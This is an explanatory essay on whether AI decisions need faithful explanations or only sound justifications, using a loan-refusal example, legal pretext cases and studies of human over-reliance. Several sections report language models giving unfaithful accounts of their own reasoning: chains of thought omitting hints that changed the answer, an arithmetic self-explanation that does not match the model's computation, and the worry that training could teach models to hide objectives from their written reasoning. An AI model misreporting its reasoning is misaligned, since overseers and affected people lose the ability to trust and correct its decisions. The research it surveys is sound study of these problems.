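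Without a formal proof, mathematicians have to review the argument themselves. In *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that research-level proofs are hard to verify without experts. The October manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known open problem in computer science. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that experts typically need months or years to review major results.

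The results with Lean proofs are a strong example of justifiability without interpretability. People outside OpenAI can't run the model, but they can run the Lean check, and if it succeeds they don't have to trust OpenAI or the model.

Many mathematicians want to understand the ideas behind a proof as well as check that it is valid. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) makes this distinction. An independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which OpenAI had consulted, holds that people still need to understand machine-written arguments, check them collectively and take responsibility for what they publish. The group has also asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that mathematicians can't use.

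### Where certificates run out

A Lean proof certifies only a formal statement. Someone still has to confirm that the statement and its definitions express what mathematicians meant by the problem. Similarly, if the school's staff forgot to list room sizes among the conditions, a timetable could pass every check and still put 30 pupils in a room for 12. Techno-Science adds that a formal proof can't establish that a result is new or important.

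For most decisions about people, nobody can state which outputs are correct. Amit and colleagues define a correct answer by a "ground truth" that fixes which outputs are right for each input. Arithmetic provides one for common divisors, but there is none for Tom's place in the kidney queue because people don't agree on exactly how much need should count against likely benefit.

Disagreement of this kind also limits statistical audits. Suppose the auditor and the developer both judge honestly whether outputs are harmful, but may disagree about up to 5% of them. Couteau and colleagues prove that no procedure, however much computing it uses, can then reliably both accept every true claim about the share of harmful outputs and reject every claim that is wrong by more than, say, 8 percentage points.

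Predictions about people can be checked against what later happens, but that is too late to certify a prediction when it is used. For the loan applicant's 31% estimate, the bank can rely only on the model's track record, which brings the problems of measuring accuracy over groups.

Even so, a program could recompute each loan applicant's score and, if the bank's policy bars the use of postcodes, flag every refusal that depends on the postcode term. The bank could run this check on all applications at almost no cost, but it would still have to use tests to defend its risk estimates and give reasons for its policy.

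## Does a justification count if it did not produce the output?

Suppose the bank tells the refused applicant in a letter that it turned her down because she had missed two payments. She did miss them, and a lender can reasonably hold that against her. The missed payments also affected the decision, since the bank would have accepted her if she had missed only one. But the letter leaves out her postcode, and the bank would also have accepted her without the postcode term.

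Someone who cares mainly about justifiability might accept this letter, because a poor payment record is a good reason to refuse a loan whatever else went into the formula. One who cares mainly about interpretability would object that the bank has left out the reason the applicant would most want to challenge. Part of this disagreement disappears once they agree on what the letter is for.

### Four uses of an account

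People might use the letter to defend this refusal, detect a forbidden reason for it, predict the bank's next decision, or work out what the applicant should change.

To defend the refusal, the bank needs sufficient reasons under its policy. If the policy lets staff consider only an applicant's own finances and payment record, the missed payments count against her, but her risk on those grounds is 21%, below the 25% limit. The stated reason is true and relevant but too weak to justify refusing her. The bank can discover this by recalculating her risk from the permitted inputs, without examining what the model did. A second applicant has the same income and postcode but has missed three payments. The model puts her risk at 50%, or 38% without the postcode term. The bank can defend refusing her on her payment record alone, even though the formula also counted her postcode.

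The letter is a poor guide to the bank's next decision. A reader would expect the bank to refuse anyone with the same income and two missed payments, but it accepts such people if they live in postcode group 0. To help readers predict decisions, an explanation has to match the model's outputs in other cases. It doesn't have to describe the steps inside the model, so a surrogate with high fidelity for similar applicants would be enough.

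Using a justification to detect a forbidden ground is more demanding, because the justification must include that ground whenever it affected the decision. If the applicant's postcode played a part, a letter that omits it may be worse than no letter, since the applicant may stop looking for other grounds. An auditor with access to the system can test for this without a justification by changing the postcode on the application and seeing whether the decision changes. But she has to suspect the postcode first, and the applicant usually can't run the test.

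Advice about what to change has to match how the system would respond. Babic and colleagues note that surrogates typically lead to advice of the form "had your income been x% higher, you would have received a loan". Suppose a surrogate doubles the effect of income, and so implies that 35,000 euros would be enough for the applicant. At that income the actual model puts her risk at 28%, and the bank refuses her again. A faithful account would give her correct advice, but some of it would be odd, such as moving to another district.

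### When sound reasons are enough

Babic and colleagues' comparison with appeals implies that sound reasons are enough, whatever produced the decision. In another of their legal examples, a judge has to decide whether "navigable waters" in the US Clean Water Act include wetlands. The arguments concern how wetlands connect to rivers and what the drafters intended. A private wish to protect wetlands would not make these arguments any better or worse.

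This is convincing because readers can weigh the arguments against the statute for themselves. The applicant can't do the same with the bank's letter, which gives neither her estimated risk nor the limit. It matters little where the stated reasons came from if a reader can check that they are sufficient for the output, but a reader who sees only a few considerations in the output's favour has to trust whoever selected them.

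Babic and colleagues make an exception for a judge who took a bribe, a case they call extreme. They don't explain why a bribe should matter if the written reasons are sound. One possible explanation is that the judge would have found reasons for the other side if it had paid her. When both sides have respectable arguments, her opinion is then no evidence that the side with the better case won. The same is true of anyone who can choose among many acceptable reasons after settling on a result, so the exception may be less extreme than it looks.

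Another explanation is that the parties are entitled to a judge who decides on the law, whatever the result. Babic and colleagues' own kidney example includes a similar norm about how the output is produced. They suggest that society may want to keep race out of "the decision-making calculus" regardless of the consequences. A hospital can't show that it complied by giving medical reasons for Tom's place in the queue. It needs a faithful account of the ranking, or a test of whether race affects it. Similarly, if a policy forbids any use of postcodes, even the refusal of the applicant with three missed payments is objectionable, though she would have been refused anyway.

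They add in a footnote that a narrative is a worse justification to the extent that it misleads. By that standard, the bank's letter is defective even for the purpose they care about most.

### Pretext

Courts that hear discrimination cases often have to decide whether a respectable reason was the real one. *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973) concerned Percy Green, a Black mechanic whom McDonnell Douglas had laid off. He had protested against the company's employment practices and had joined a protest in which drivers blocked roads to the plant. When he applied to return, the company refused and cited the illegal protest. The US Supreme Court accepted that this was a legitimate reason on its face, but held that Green must still have a chance to prove it was a pretext, for instance by showing that the company had kept or rehired white workers who had done something comparably serious.

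*McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995) concerned whether an employer could justify a dismissal with a reason it discovered afterwards. A newspaper dismissed a 62-year-old employee, then learned that she had copied confidential documents and said it would have dismissed her for that alone. For the purposes of the appeal, the courts assumed that the real reason was her age. The Supreme Court held that the later discovery did not excuse the dismissal, because the newspaper could not have acted on something it didn't know. But the discovery did reduce what she could recover. The Court said that in such cases employers should generally not have to reinstate the employee, and should normally owe back pay only until the day they discovered the misconduct.

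So a sound reason that did not influence the decision did not make the decision lawful, though it affected what the employer owed. The same approach seems sensible for the applicant with three missed payments. The bank should stop using her postcode if its policy forbids that, but that doesn't mean she should get the loan.

The comparison with human pretext is imperfect. An employer who gives a pretext usually knows the real reason, whereas the bank's staff might write "two missed payments" in good faith because nobody has told them what the postcode term does. The applicant is in much the same position either way.

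Courts face this problem when judges use machine learning. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, describe INACIA, a Brazilian system in which a language model sorts cases by whether they are grounded in law. The model is instructed to choose a category and then give specific reasons supporting it. Metikoš and van Domselaar argue that whether litigants need a faithful explanation or only a plausible approximation depends on why they should be able to contest such systems. One purpose is to correct errors, and another is to respect litigants' dignity. A litigant could use the model's stated reasons to find a mistake of law even if those reasons had no effect on the category. But if the model had responded to something irrelevant, such as the document's style, she would probably not learn this from a well-written legal argument.

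### A correct sum and an incorrect explanation

A language model can give an unfaithful account of a correct answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an example from the same study of Claude 3.5 Haiku that traced the route from Dallas to Austin. The researchers asked the model for 36 + 59 and found that it reached its answer, 95, by combining two main paths that ran in parallel. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other worked out the last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

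When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing it internally.

The finding is limited by that study's method, which captures only part of the model's computation. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three other mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a kind of helix. They propose that these models add by manipulating the helices, using what they call a "Clock" algorithm. This mechanism differs from the one in Claude, but it isn't the schoolbook method either.

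The model's explanation still justifies the answer completely. It works like a certificate, in that anyone who follows the carrying method would find that 36 + 59 is 95, even if the model had guessed.

A justification that did not produce the output can defend that answer well, but it is less useful for predicting whether the next answer will be right. A pupil who adds two-digit numbers by carrying can apply the same steps to ten-digit numbers. A reader who believed a description of the model as adding by carrying might expect the same of it, but if the model actually combines an estimate with a memorised last digit, it may not manage the longer sums.

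This defence fails for the bank's letter because two missed payments are compatible with both a refusal and an acceptance, whereas the carrying method leads only to 95.

### Does written reasoning mention what changed the answer?

The model explained the sum after answering, so its explanation could not have influenced the answer. Many language models now write out their reasoning first, in what researchers call a chain of thought, and this text could be part of how they reach the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that it is nevertheless not enough to explain the answer without further checks. They set four conditions for a faithful account:

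- Causal relevance means that altering a step would affect the answer.
- Causal dependence means that the answer really results from the stated reasoning.
- Completeness means that the text discloses every critical factor.
- Soundness means that the steps meet the appropriate standards, such as logic or legal rules.

The last condition, soundness, fits badly with the others. Barez and colleagues call all four conditions jointly necessary, but they also write that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can reason incorrectly. An accurate report of bad reasoning is still faithful, so soundness belongs with justification rather than faithfulness. The explanation of the sum is sound, but it fails the tests of dependence and completeness.

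The usual way to test completeness is to plant something in the prompt that changes the answer and see whether the written reasoning mentions it. Barez and colleagues describe an early test from 2023, in which Turpin and co-authors rearranged multiple-choice options so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the explanations never mentioned the pattern.

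Chen and co-authors ran a larger test in 2025 on models trained to reason at length. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the answer. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. These figures became the standard evidence that a model's written reasoning often omits what influenced its answer.

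The earlier results don't hold for all models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested the same six types of hint on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted the rate better than size did. The rate also varied by type of hint, and was 53.9% for sycophancy hints, which test whether a model goes along with somebody's suggested answer.

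Even at the best of these rates, the reasoning would omit the deciding hint in one affected answer out of ten. The person who receives the answer may be much worse off, because she often doesn't see the reasoning. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. He takes this as a sign that models recognise a hint's influence and then suppress it. A more mundane explanation is that final answers are shorter and leave out most of the reasoning. Under either explanation, an applicant who receives only the final answer usually isn't told about the hint.

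All these rates depend on how a person or program decides what counts as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A difference of a few points between two models therefore means little, though the gap between 40% and 90% is too large to dismiss on these grounds.

Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers about chains of thought. They found that 217 based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the written reasoning reflects the model's computation. Among medical papers, 14 of 35 did so.

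They accept that an unfaithful account can help. A model might reach a diagnosis by recognising a similar case from its training data, then defend it with textbook medicine. A doctor could use that argument to check the diagnosis. But they worry that she may trust the model too much as a result, and that the argument could hide a systematic error in how the model reaches its diagnoses. In terms of the four uses, the argument helps her defend or reject this diagnosis but may mislead her about later ones.

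Barez and colleagues give three reasons to expect more of a model than of a person, even though people also rationalise. Outsiders can cross-examine people in important jobs against documents and other evidence. Researchers are allowed to inspect a model's internal activity, which nobody may freely do to a person. Training can also teach a model to keep objectives out of its written reasoning. The last reason is the strongest, because it suggests that the written reasoning could become less informative as developers train against it.

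### Leaving something out

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that leaving out a hint doesn't make the reasoning unfaithful. A model does many things at once, so any short account of it has to be selective. The hint tests may therefore be detecting incomplete accounts rather than false ones. The bank's letter is also incomplete rather than false, since the missed payments did contribute to the refusal.

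The study first reproduced the usual result with three small models and three kinds of hint. At least 80% of the chains of thought failed to mention a hint that had changed the answer. The study then replaced each of those chains with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so the text had affected the answer even though it left out the hint.

To find out how a hint could act through text that never mentions it, they separated two effects:

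1. For the direct effect, they added the hint to the question but kept the reasoning that the model had written without it.
2. For the indirect effect, they removed the hint from the question but inserted the reasoning that the model had written with it.

They measured how much each change raised the probability of the hinted answer. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models, which means some of the professor's influence passed through the reasoning even though the professor did not appear in it.

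This is good evidence that such reasoning affects the output, but it doesn't help someone find out whether a decision rested on a forbidden ground. If a bank's language model wrote a letter that carried the influence of a postcode into the decision without mentioning it, the letter would be part of how the bank discriminated, and the applicant couldn't tell.

Zaman and Srivastava also asked the models the same question many times. With the professor's hint, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. For hints hidden in metadata or in marks beside the answers, more attempts made little difference. If every attempt had the same independent chance of mentioning the hint, a 13% chance per attempt would be enough to reach nearly 90% in 16. At that rate, an auditor who asked 16 times would probably see the hint mentioned,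 but an applicant who received one letter probably would not.

Some of Zaman and Srivastava's measurements are also shaky because they rely on another language model to judge whether a text mentioned the hint. They report that its precision was only 36% and its recall 31%, so most of the mentions it flagged were wrong and it missed most of the real ones. They repeated two of their other tests on texts that didn't contain the words of the hint at all and reached the same conclusions, but the figures for repeated attempts depend on the judge.

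No measure has settled the dispute. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) notes that there is no gold standard for faithfulness when nobody knows the model's underlying reasoning, so researchers use proxies. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compares such measures with human labels and reports that they fail to detect unfaithful reasoning when the model's answer is wrong, which is when a user most needs a warning.

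### Testing the four uses separately

Researchers could measure how much faithfulness matters for each use if they worked with a system whose computation they knew exactly. The loan formula would do. They would take a set of refusals, half of which the bank's policy supports and half of which depend on the postcode, and randomly assign each participant to one kind of letter:

- a full breakdown of the score, including the postcode
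- a true but partial reason, such as two missed payments
- an argument that a second program constructs from the policy and the permitted facts alone, in the manner of the reconstructive explanations for expert systems, or a notice that it couldn't construct one
- the bare decision

Every participant would know the policy and do four tasks: judge whether the policy supports the refusal, predict the bank's decisions on new applicants, say whether the bank uses a forbidden ground, and advise the applicant on what to change. The researchers would rerun the formula with the suggested change to see whether the advice worked. For the question about forbidden grounds, they should also vary how many letters each participant sees, because a pattern may become visible only across many letters.

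If participants with the separately constructed arguments judged refusals as accurately as those with the full breakdown, faithfulness would add nothing to the defence of a single output. They might do better, since the second program has already checked whether the permitted facts are sufficient. They would probably do worse on the other three tasks, and the gap would measure how much an unfaithful account reduces their performance. The researchers would need about 290 independent judgements for each kind of letter to distinguish a 70% success rate from an 80% one by the usual statistical standards.

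They should then repeat the experiment with a vaguer policy, one that tells staff to weigh income and payment record but sets no limit. The second program could construct a plausible argument for almost any refusal, including those based on the postcode. If participants approved many more of the bad refusals, that would support the concern about pretext and suggest that Babic and colleagues' position is most defensible where the norm is precise enough for a reader to check.

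A version with language models would be harder to interpret. Researchers can plant a hint and know that it changed the answer, which is enough to test whether readers detect a forbidden reason. But they don't know everything else that influenced the answer, so they couldn't write the full breakdown to compare the other letters against.

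## Do justifications and interpretations help people catch wrong outputs?

In Ye and Johnson's study, auditors accepted an expert system's advice more readily when it came with a justification, but that is only an improvement if people still reject wrong advice. In later experiments, researchers deliberately included wrong outputs and counted how often people accepted them, which they call over-reliance. Rejecting a correct output is under-reliance. A good experiment measures both, because an explanation that makes people suspicious of every output will reduce over-reliance without helping them tell right outputs from wrong ones.

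### A house-price model with visible weights

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people benefit from seeing a model's weights. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices, most with help from a linear model like the loan formula. In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, everyone with a model saw the same apartments and the same predictions. The researchers varied only whether the model used two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and whether participants saw the weights. Another group had no model.

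People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were much better at guessing what it would predict, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without its weights. On ordinary apartments, following the model more closely would have made their own estimates more accurate, because the model's estimates were better than theirs.

The researchers then tested whether people could catch a mistake. Both versions of the model added $350,000 per bathroom and ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so they overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see the weights corrected this price less than those who couldn't. The effect was small. Based on the published test statistics, seeing the weights accounts for just under 1% of the variation in people's corrections, and about 3% in a repeat with 750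 new participants and lower prices.

The other two experiments suggest that the weights, although they described the model correctly, distracted people from the apartment's three bathrooms. When participants had to estimate each price before they saw the model, those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the last experiment, some participants got a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

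### Highlights, arguments and heatmaps

Many earlier studies reported that explanations made people more accurate. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that the model in those studies was more accurate than the people, who could have done even better by always following its answers. They therefore chose examples on which the model was about as accurate as their participants. The 1,626 participants either judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered reasoning questions from the US law-school admission test.

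On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's recommendation and its confidence were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw the words that had most influenced the model, highlighted using LIME, were right 88% of the time. No type of explanation made people significantly more accurate than showing just the recommendation and confidence on any of the three tasks.

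These averages combine two opposite effects. Explaining the model's answer tended to make people more accurate when the model was right, but it made them less accurate on the beer reviews and law-school questions when the model was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, possibly because most people found the model's mistakes there easy to spot.

The law-school questions are the closest of the three tasks to a test of justifications. The researchers found no program that could write reasonable explanations, so they wrote the explanations themselves. For correct answers, they condensed the explanations in a preparation book, and for wrong answers, they wrote supporting arguments in the same tone. The explanations made a plausible case for each answer but were unrelated to how the model had chosen it. They made people more likely to accept wrong answers.

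*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar test with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians saw descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Without a model, they were right 73.0% of the time. A standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when it came with a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray it had relied on.

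The researchers also showed the clinicians predictions from deliberately biased models. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one model that gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. That model's heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, which should have made a clinician suspicious. Biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heatmaps and by 9.1 with them.

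The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heatmaps could have been slightly harmful or moderately helpful. The study is stronger evidence that they weren't enough, because even with heatmaps the clinicians did clearly worse than they had with no model. But each clinician saw only three biased predictions, which gave them little chance to notice a pattern.

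A later study of brain scans also found little benefit from maps showing which parts of an image influenced a model's prediction. Thirty-five neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone and 87.7% with the model's prediction. With a map as well, they were right 88.5% of the time, which was not a significant further gain. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates the study as having a low risk of bias.

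### Language models that argue for wrong answers

Language models now give reasons with most of their answers, and these reasons are easier to read than weights or heatmaps. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied explanations that give details in support of an answer, and so attempt to justify it, whether or not they describe how the model reached it.

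The researchers chose 12 factual questions, each with two possible answers, that most people in a pilot study had got wrong. They asked GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, to explain why the correct answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct. It wrote a paragraph supporting each. In the main experiment, 308 people each answered eight of the questions with help from an imaginary model called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta gave an answer alone or added an explanation, three links to relevant web pages, or both. The table gives the share of people whose final answer was correct.

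| What Theta provided | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

An explanation made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the protection the sources gave.

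The best format depends on how often the model is right. If people reacted the same way to a more accurate model, explanations alone would produce more correct final answers than sources alone once the model was right more than about 75% of the time. At 90%, people with explanations would be right about 72% of the time and people with sources about 69%, but someone who accepted every answer would be right 90% of the time. So persuasive explanations could improve an organisation's average results while its staff caught fewer of the model's mistakes.

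Three of the explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but it also listed populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put Brazil's share at about half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions occurred naturally, in only three questions, and those questions may also have been easier, which could explain some of the difference. Even so, most people accepted an answer that the numbers in the same paragraph disproved. The responses date from mid-2024, and newer models probably contradict themselves less often, so readers would see one of the few signs of a wrong answer less often.

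*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), by Warren and co-authors, reports a more encouraging result from a fact-checking experiment. Participants saw a claim, a model's verdict on it and the model's certainty. They also saw an explanation of the verdict, an explanation of the uncertainty, or neither, and could click to reveal two passages of evidence. The explanations did not increase over-reliance. Participants' comments suggest that they often used the evidence to recognise persuasive but misleading explanations.

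Kim and colleagues' participants accepted more wrong answers when they saw an explanation, even when they also had sources, so access to evidence can't fully explain the different results. One possible reason for the difference is that a short passage takes less effort to check than three web pages.

### What checking costs

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets her verify the model's answer. Their example is a program that says whether there is a path through a maze. If it gives only an answer, the user has to trust it or solve the maze herself. If it also draws the path, she can check whether the line crosses a wall. They compare the path to a certificate because it is hard to find but easy to check.

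A model that is usually wrong can help someone who can tell when it is right. In one example, Avery sorts images into 1,000 classes and is right 80% of the time. Her program is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let her recognise when it is. She accepts those answers and does the rest herself, raising her accuracy to 10% + 0.8 × 90% = 82%.

Checking is harder when the output is a comparison. Suppose the program picks the nearest of three exits. A line to that exit proves that it can be reached but not that the other two are further away, so Fok and Weld expect the user would need to see the shortest path to all three. Tom's place in the kidney queue is similarly hard to check because it depends on the other patients.

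To support their argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the model's output. In all five where it did, people working with the model did better than either the people or the model alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three it was also true without explanations.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the studies after the results were known. All five successes involved mazes or questions with definite answers. The studies of lending, bail and medical treatment are all in the other group, and Fok and Weld accept that for many such decisions no explanation could make the answer easy to verify. The thesis is also close to a truism, as they partly admit. Its practical value is the claim that feature weights and highlighted words, the most common explanations in these studies, usually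 don't let people verify the answer.

People may not check an output even when they can. Of Kim and colleagues' 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open any. Participants chose whether to open sources, so some of this difference may be because more careful people opened them. Opening a source also roughly doubled the time people spent on a question.

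Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat checking an AI's output as a choice about effort. They ran five experiments in which a total of 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated program suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, it also highlighted its path, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

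The highlighted path made no difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes, although the researchers had expected a reduction in the medium ones. It reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, because following a line was much less work than solving the maze. The researchers then varied how hard the explanations were to check, for example by replacing the line with written directions ("left, up, right"). Explanations that took less effort to check reduced over-reliance more. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when correct answers earned them more money.

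The results suggest how to design a justification that staff will check, although mazes are very different from lending. A clerk reviewing the refusal of the applicant with two missed payments could recalculate the risk without the postcode, but a fluent paragraph about the missed payments would give her no reason to make the effort. If the software instead showed her the risk without the postcode, 21%, next to the 25% limit, she would see at once that the policy didn't support the refusal.

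### People who decide and people who inspect

These experiments count against one argument for interpretability, that people who can see how a model works will notice its mistakes as they use it. They count much less against the argument from the pneumonia records. Caruana and colleagues found the asthma rule by examining the model as a whole, with time to compare its graphs with medical knowledge, rather than while deciding whether to admit a patient. Fok and Weld limit their thesis to people who make decisions with a model's advice, and expect explanations to be more useful for debugging and auditing.

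A clinician who sees three odd heatmaps from a biased X-ray model during a diagnosis may explain them away, but an inspector who looks through 200 of them, and whose only job is to find faults, would probably notice that the model keeps highlighting bones. This is a guess, because Jabbour and colleagues didn't test it. Still, an organisation that wants the benefits of interpretability should give someone the job of looking for faults before relying on the model's users to notice them.

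A justifiability requirement is too weak if it only requires a system to supply reasons, because GPT-4o could supply reasons for both answers to every one of Kim and colleagues' questions. Reasons help people catch errors when they include something that would look different if the output were wrong, such as a figure to compare with a limit or a passage the reader can open.

### Liking an explanation and using it well

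Researchers often measure whether people trust a system, are satisfied with it or understand it. These are easier to measure than error detection, but none is a reliable substitute for it. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, one group saw written arguments for the model's answers to the law-school questions, with a second argument for the runner-up answer when the model was unsure. Another group saw just the model's confidence. In the first group, 63% found the model's assistance useful, compared with 45% in the second, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Kim and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how well Theta justified its answer. Explanations without sources scored 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong.

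Explanations can also discourage people from asking questions. After a wrong answer without an explanation or sources, people wanted to ask Theta a follow-up question 65% of the time, compared with 28% when the wrong answer came with an explanation. A company that treated fewer follow-up questions as a sign of satisfaction would mistake this drop for an improvement.

Understanding a model is different from catching its mistakes. The people who saw the two-feature house-price model could predict its output well but still missed its mistake. People can also believe they understand a model when they don't. Kim and colleagues interviewed 16 people before their experiment, and nine thought ChatGPT's explanations at least partly described how it had reached its answers.

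Fok and Weld point out that researchers use the phrase "correct reliance" in two ways. Many call it appropriate to accept an output if it turns out to be right. Suppose two loan applicants have identical details, the model predicts that both will repay, and a clerk accepts both predictions. If one applicant repays and the other defaults, this definition makes her reliance appropriate in the first case and inappropriate in the second, although she could not have told the applicants apart. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether she had good grounds to expect the model to do better than she would. That is fairer to her, but it requires researchers to know how accurate she and the model usually are.

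Decision subjects need to know whether to challenge an output, since they don't choose whether to accept it. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, showed 267 people a fictional loan process, with or without explanations, human oversight and a right to contest the decision. Explanations made people rate the information they received as fairer, and a right to contest made them rate the procedure as fairer. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight affected either rating.

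A process can seem fair to people who could never get a wrong refusal overturned. To measure whether people can challenge decisions successfully, researchers would have to include wrong refusals, let participants appeal, and count how many wrong refusals a reviewer reversed and how many sound ones the reviewer upheld. Kolarova and Schmude, who recommend justifications for people who want to contest a decision, didn't run such a test. They also think that institutions, not the people affected, should bear the main responsibility for checking whether decisions are legitimate. The experiments support them on this point, since clinicians missed errors even with the X-rays in front of them, and an applicant with a letter would have even less chance of finding an error.

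### The comparison that is missing

None of these experiments directly compares justifications with interpretations on the same task with planted errors. Bansal and colleagues came closest. Some of their participants saw an interpretation of the model, in which LIME highlighted the phrases in a review that had influenced it. Others saw a justification of the model's answer, in which an expert highlighted phrases that supported it. They found no significant difference in accuracy, but the two kinds of highlight looked almost the same on screen, and neither contained an argument.

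Newer work mostly compares different kinds of written answers. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*, for example, describes an experiment in which physicians got either no advice or a language model's advice in the form of a standard answer, a list of possible diagnoses or a chain of thought. None of these formats shows physicians what relationships the model has learned.

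A direct comparison could use the pneumonia model, because people can read it exactly. Researchers would plant two kinds of error. Some would affect a single patient, such as a mistyped heart rate. Others would affect a whole group, as the asthma rule does. All participants would be doctors who saw the same predictions and the model's confidence, and the researchers would randomly assign them to one of five conditions:

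- no further information
- the model's graphs, with the patient's position marked on each
- a written argument for the prediction
- the relevant entries from the patient's record and from medical guidelines
- the written argument together with those entries

Doctors would make decisions about patients one at a time. In a separate task, other doctors would get an hour to examine the model and say whether a hospital should use it.

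If doctors with the graphs rejected more wrong predictions than the other groups, without rejecting more correct ones, that would favour an interpretability requirement even for everyday decisions. If doctors with the argument and the entries did best, that would favour justifiability. They would have to do better than doctors with the entries alone, because otherwise the argument would have added nothing. If doctors with only the argument accepted more wrong predictions than doctors with no information, a rule that required only reasons would make patients less safe.

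The answer could easily differ between the two kinds of error. A doctor might catch a mistyped heart rate by comparing the argument with the patient's record, but never suspect the asthma rule because every argument that relied on it sounded reasonable. Doctors who spent an hour with the graphs might notice the asthma rule and miss the mistyped heart rate. A hospital would then need both requirements and would have to assign them to different people.

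## Writing and testing a justifiability requirement

Nobody can test the sentence "the software's refusals shall be reasonable", because the bank and the applicant may mean different things by "reasonable". To make it testable, an engineer adds a fit criterion, a measurable test that decides whether the system has met the requirement. The law often doesn't provide one. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) notes that the EU's data-protection and online-platform laws provide for explanations but give no guidelines for turning those provisions into concrete system requirements. Whoever commissions the software therefore has to decide six things:

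- the norm that the output must satisfy
- the evidence that counts, and where it comes from
- the unit under judgement, which may be one output or the whole system
- the addressee, who must be able to follow the justification
- the reviewer, who decides whether it passes
- the consequence if it fails

The requirement can be useless if the contract omits the norm or the consequence of unjustified outputs. Without a specified norm, the supplier can choose one that suits the outputs after seeing them. The bank can also record a hundred unjustified refusals and change nothing if the contract doesn't specify a consequence.

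### The parts of an argument

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided arguments into six parts in 1958, and his scheme is convenient for setting out the norm and the evidence. The table applies it to the applicant with two missed payments.

| Part | Function | In the loan refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The conclusion | The bank should refuse her |
| Data | The facts offered in support | She earns 30,000 euros and has missed two payments |
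| Warrant | The rule that leads from the data to the claim | Refuse anyone whose estimated risk, judged on her own finances and payment record, exceeds 25% |
| Backing | The support for the rule | The board adopted the policy, and the bank has checked its risk estimates against past loans |
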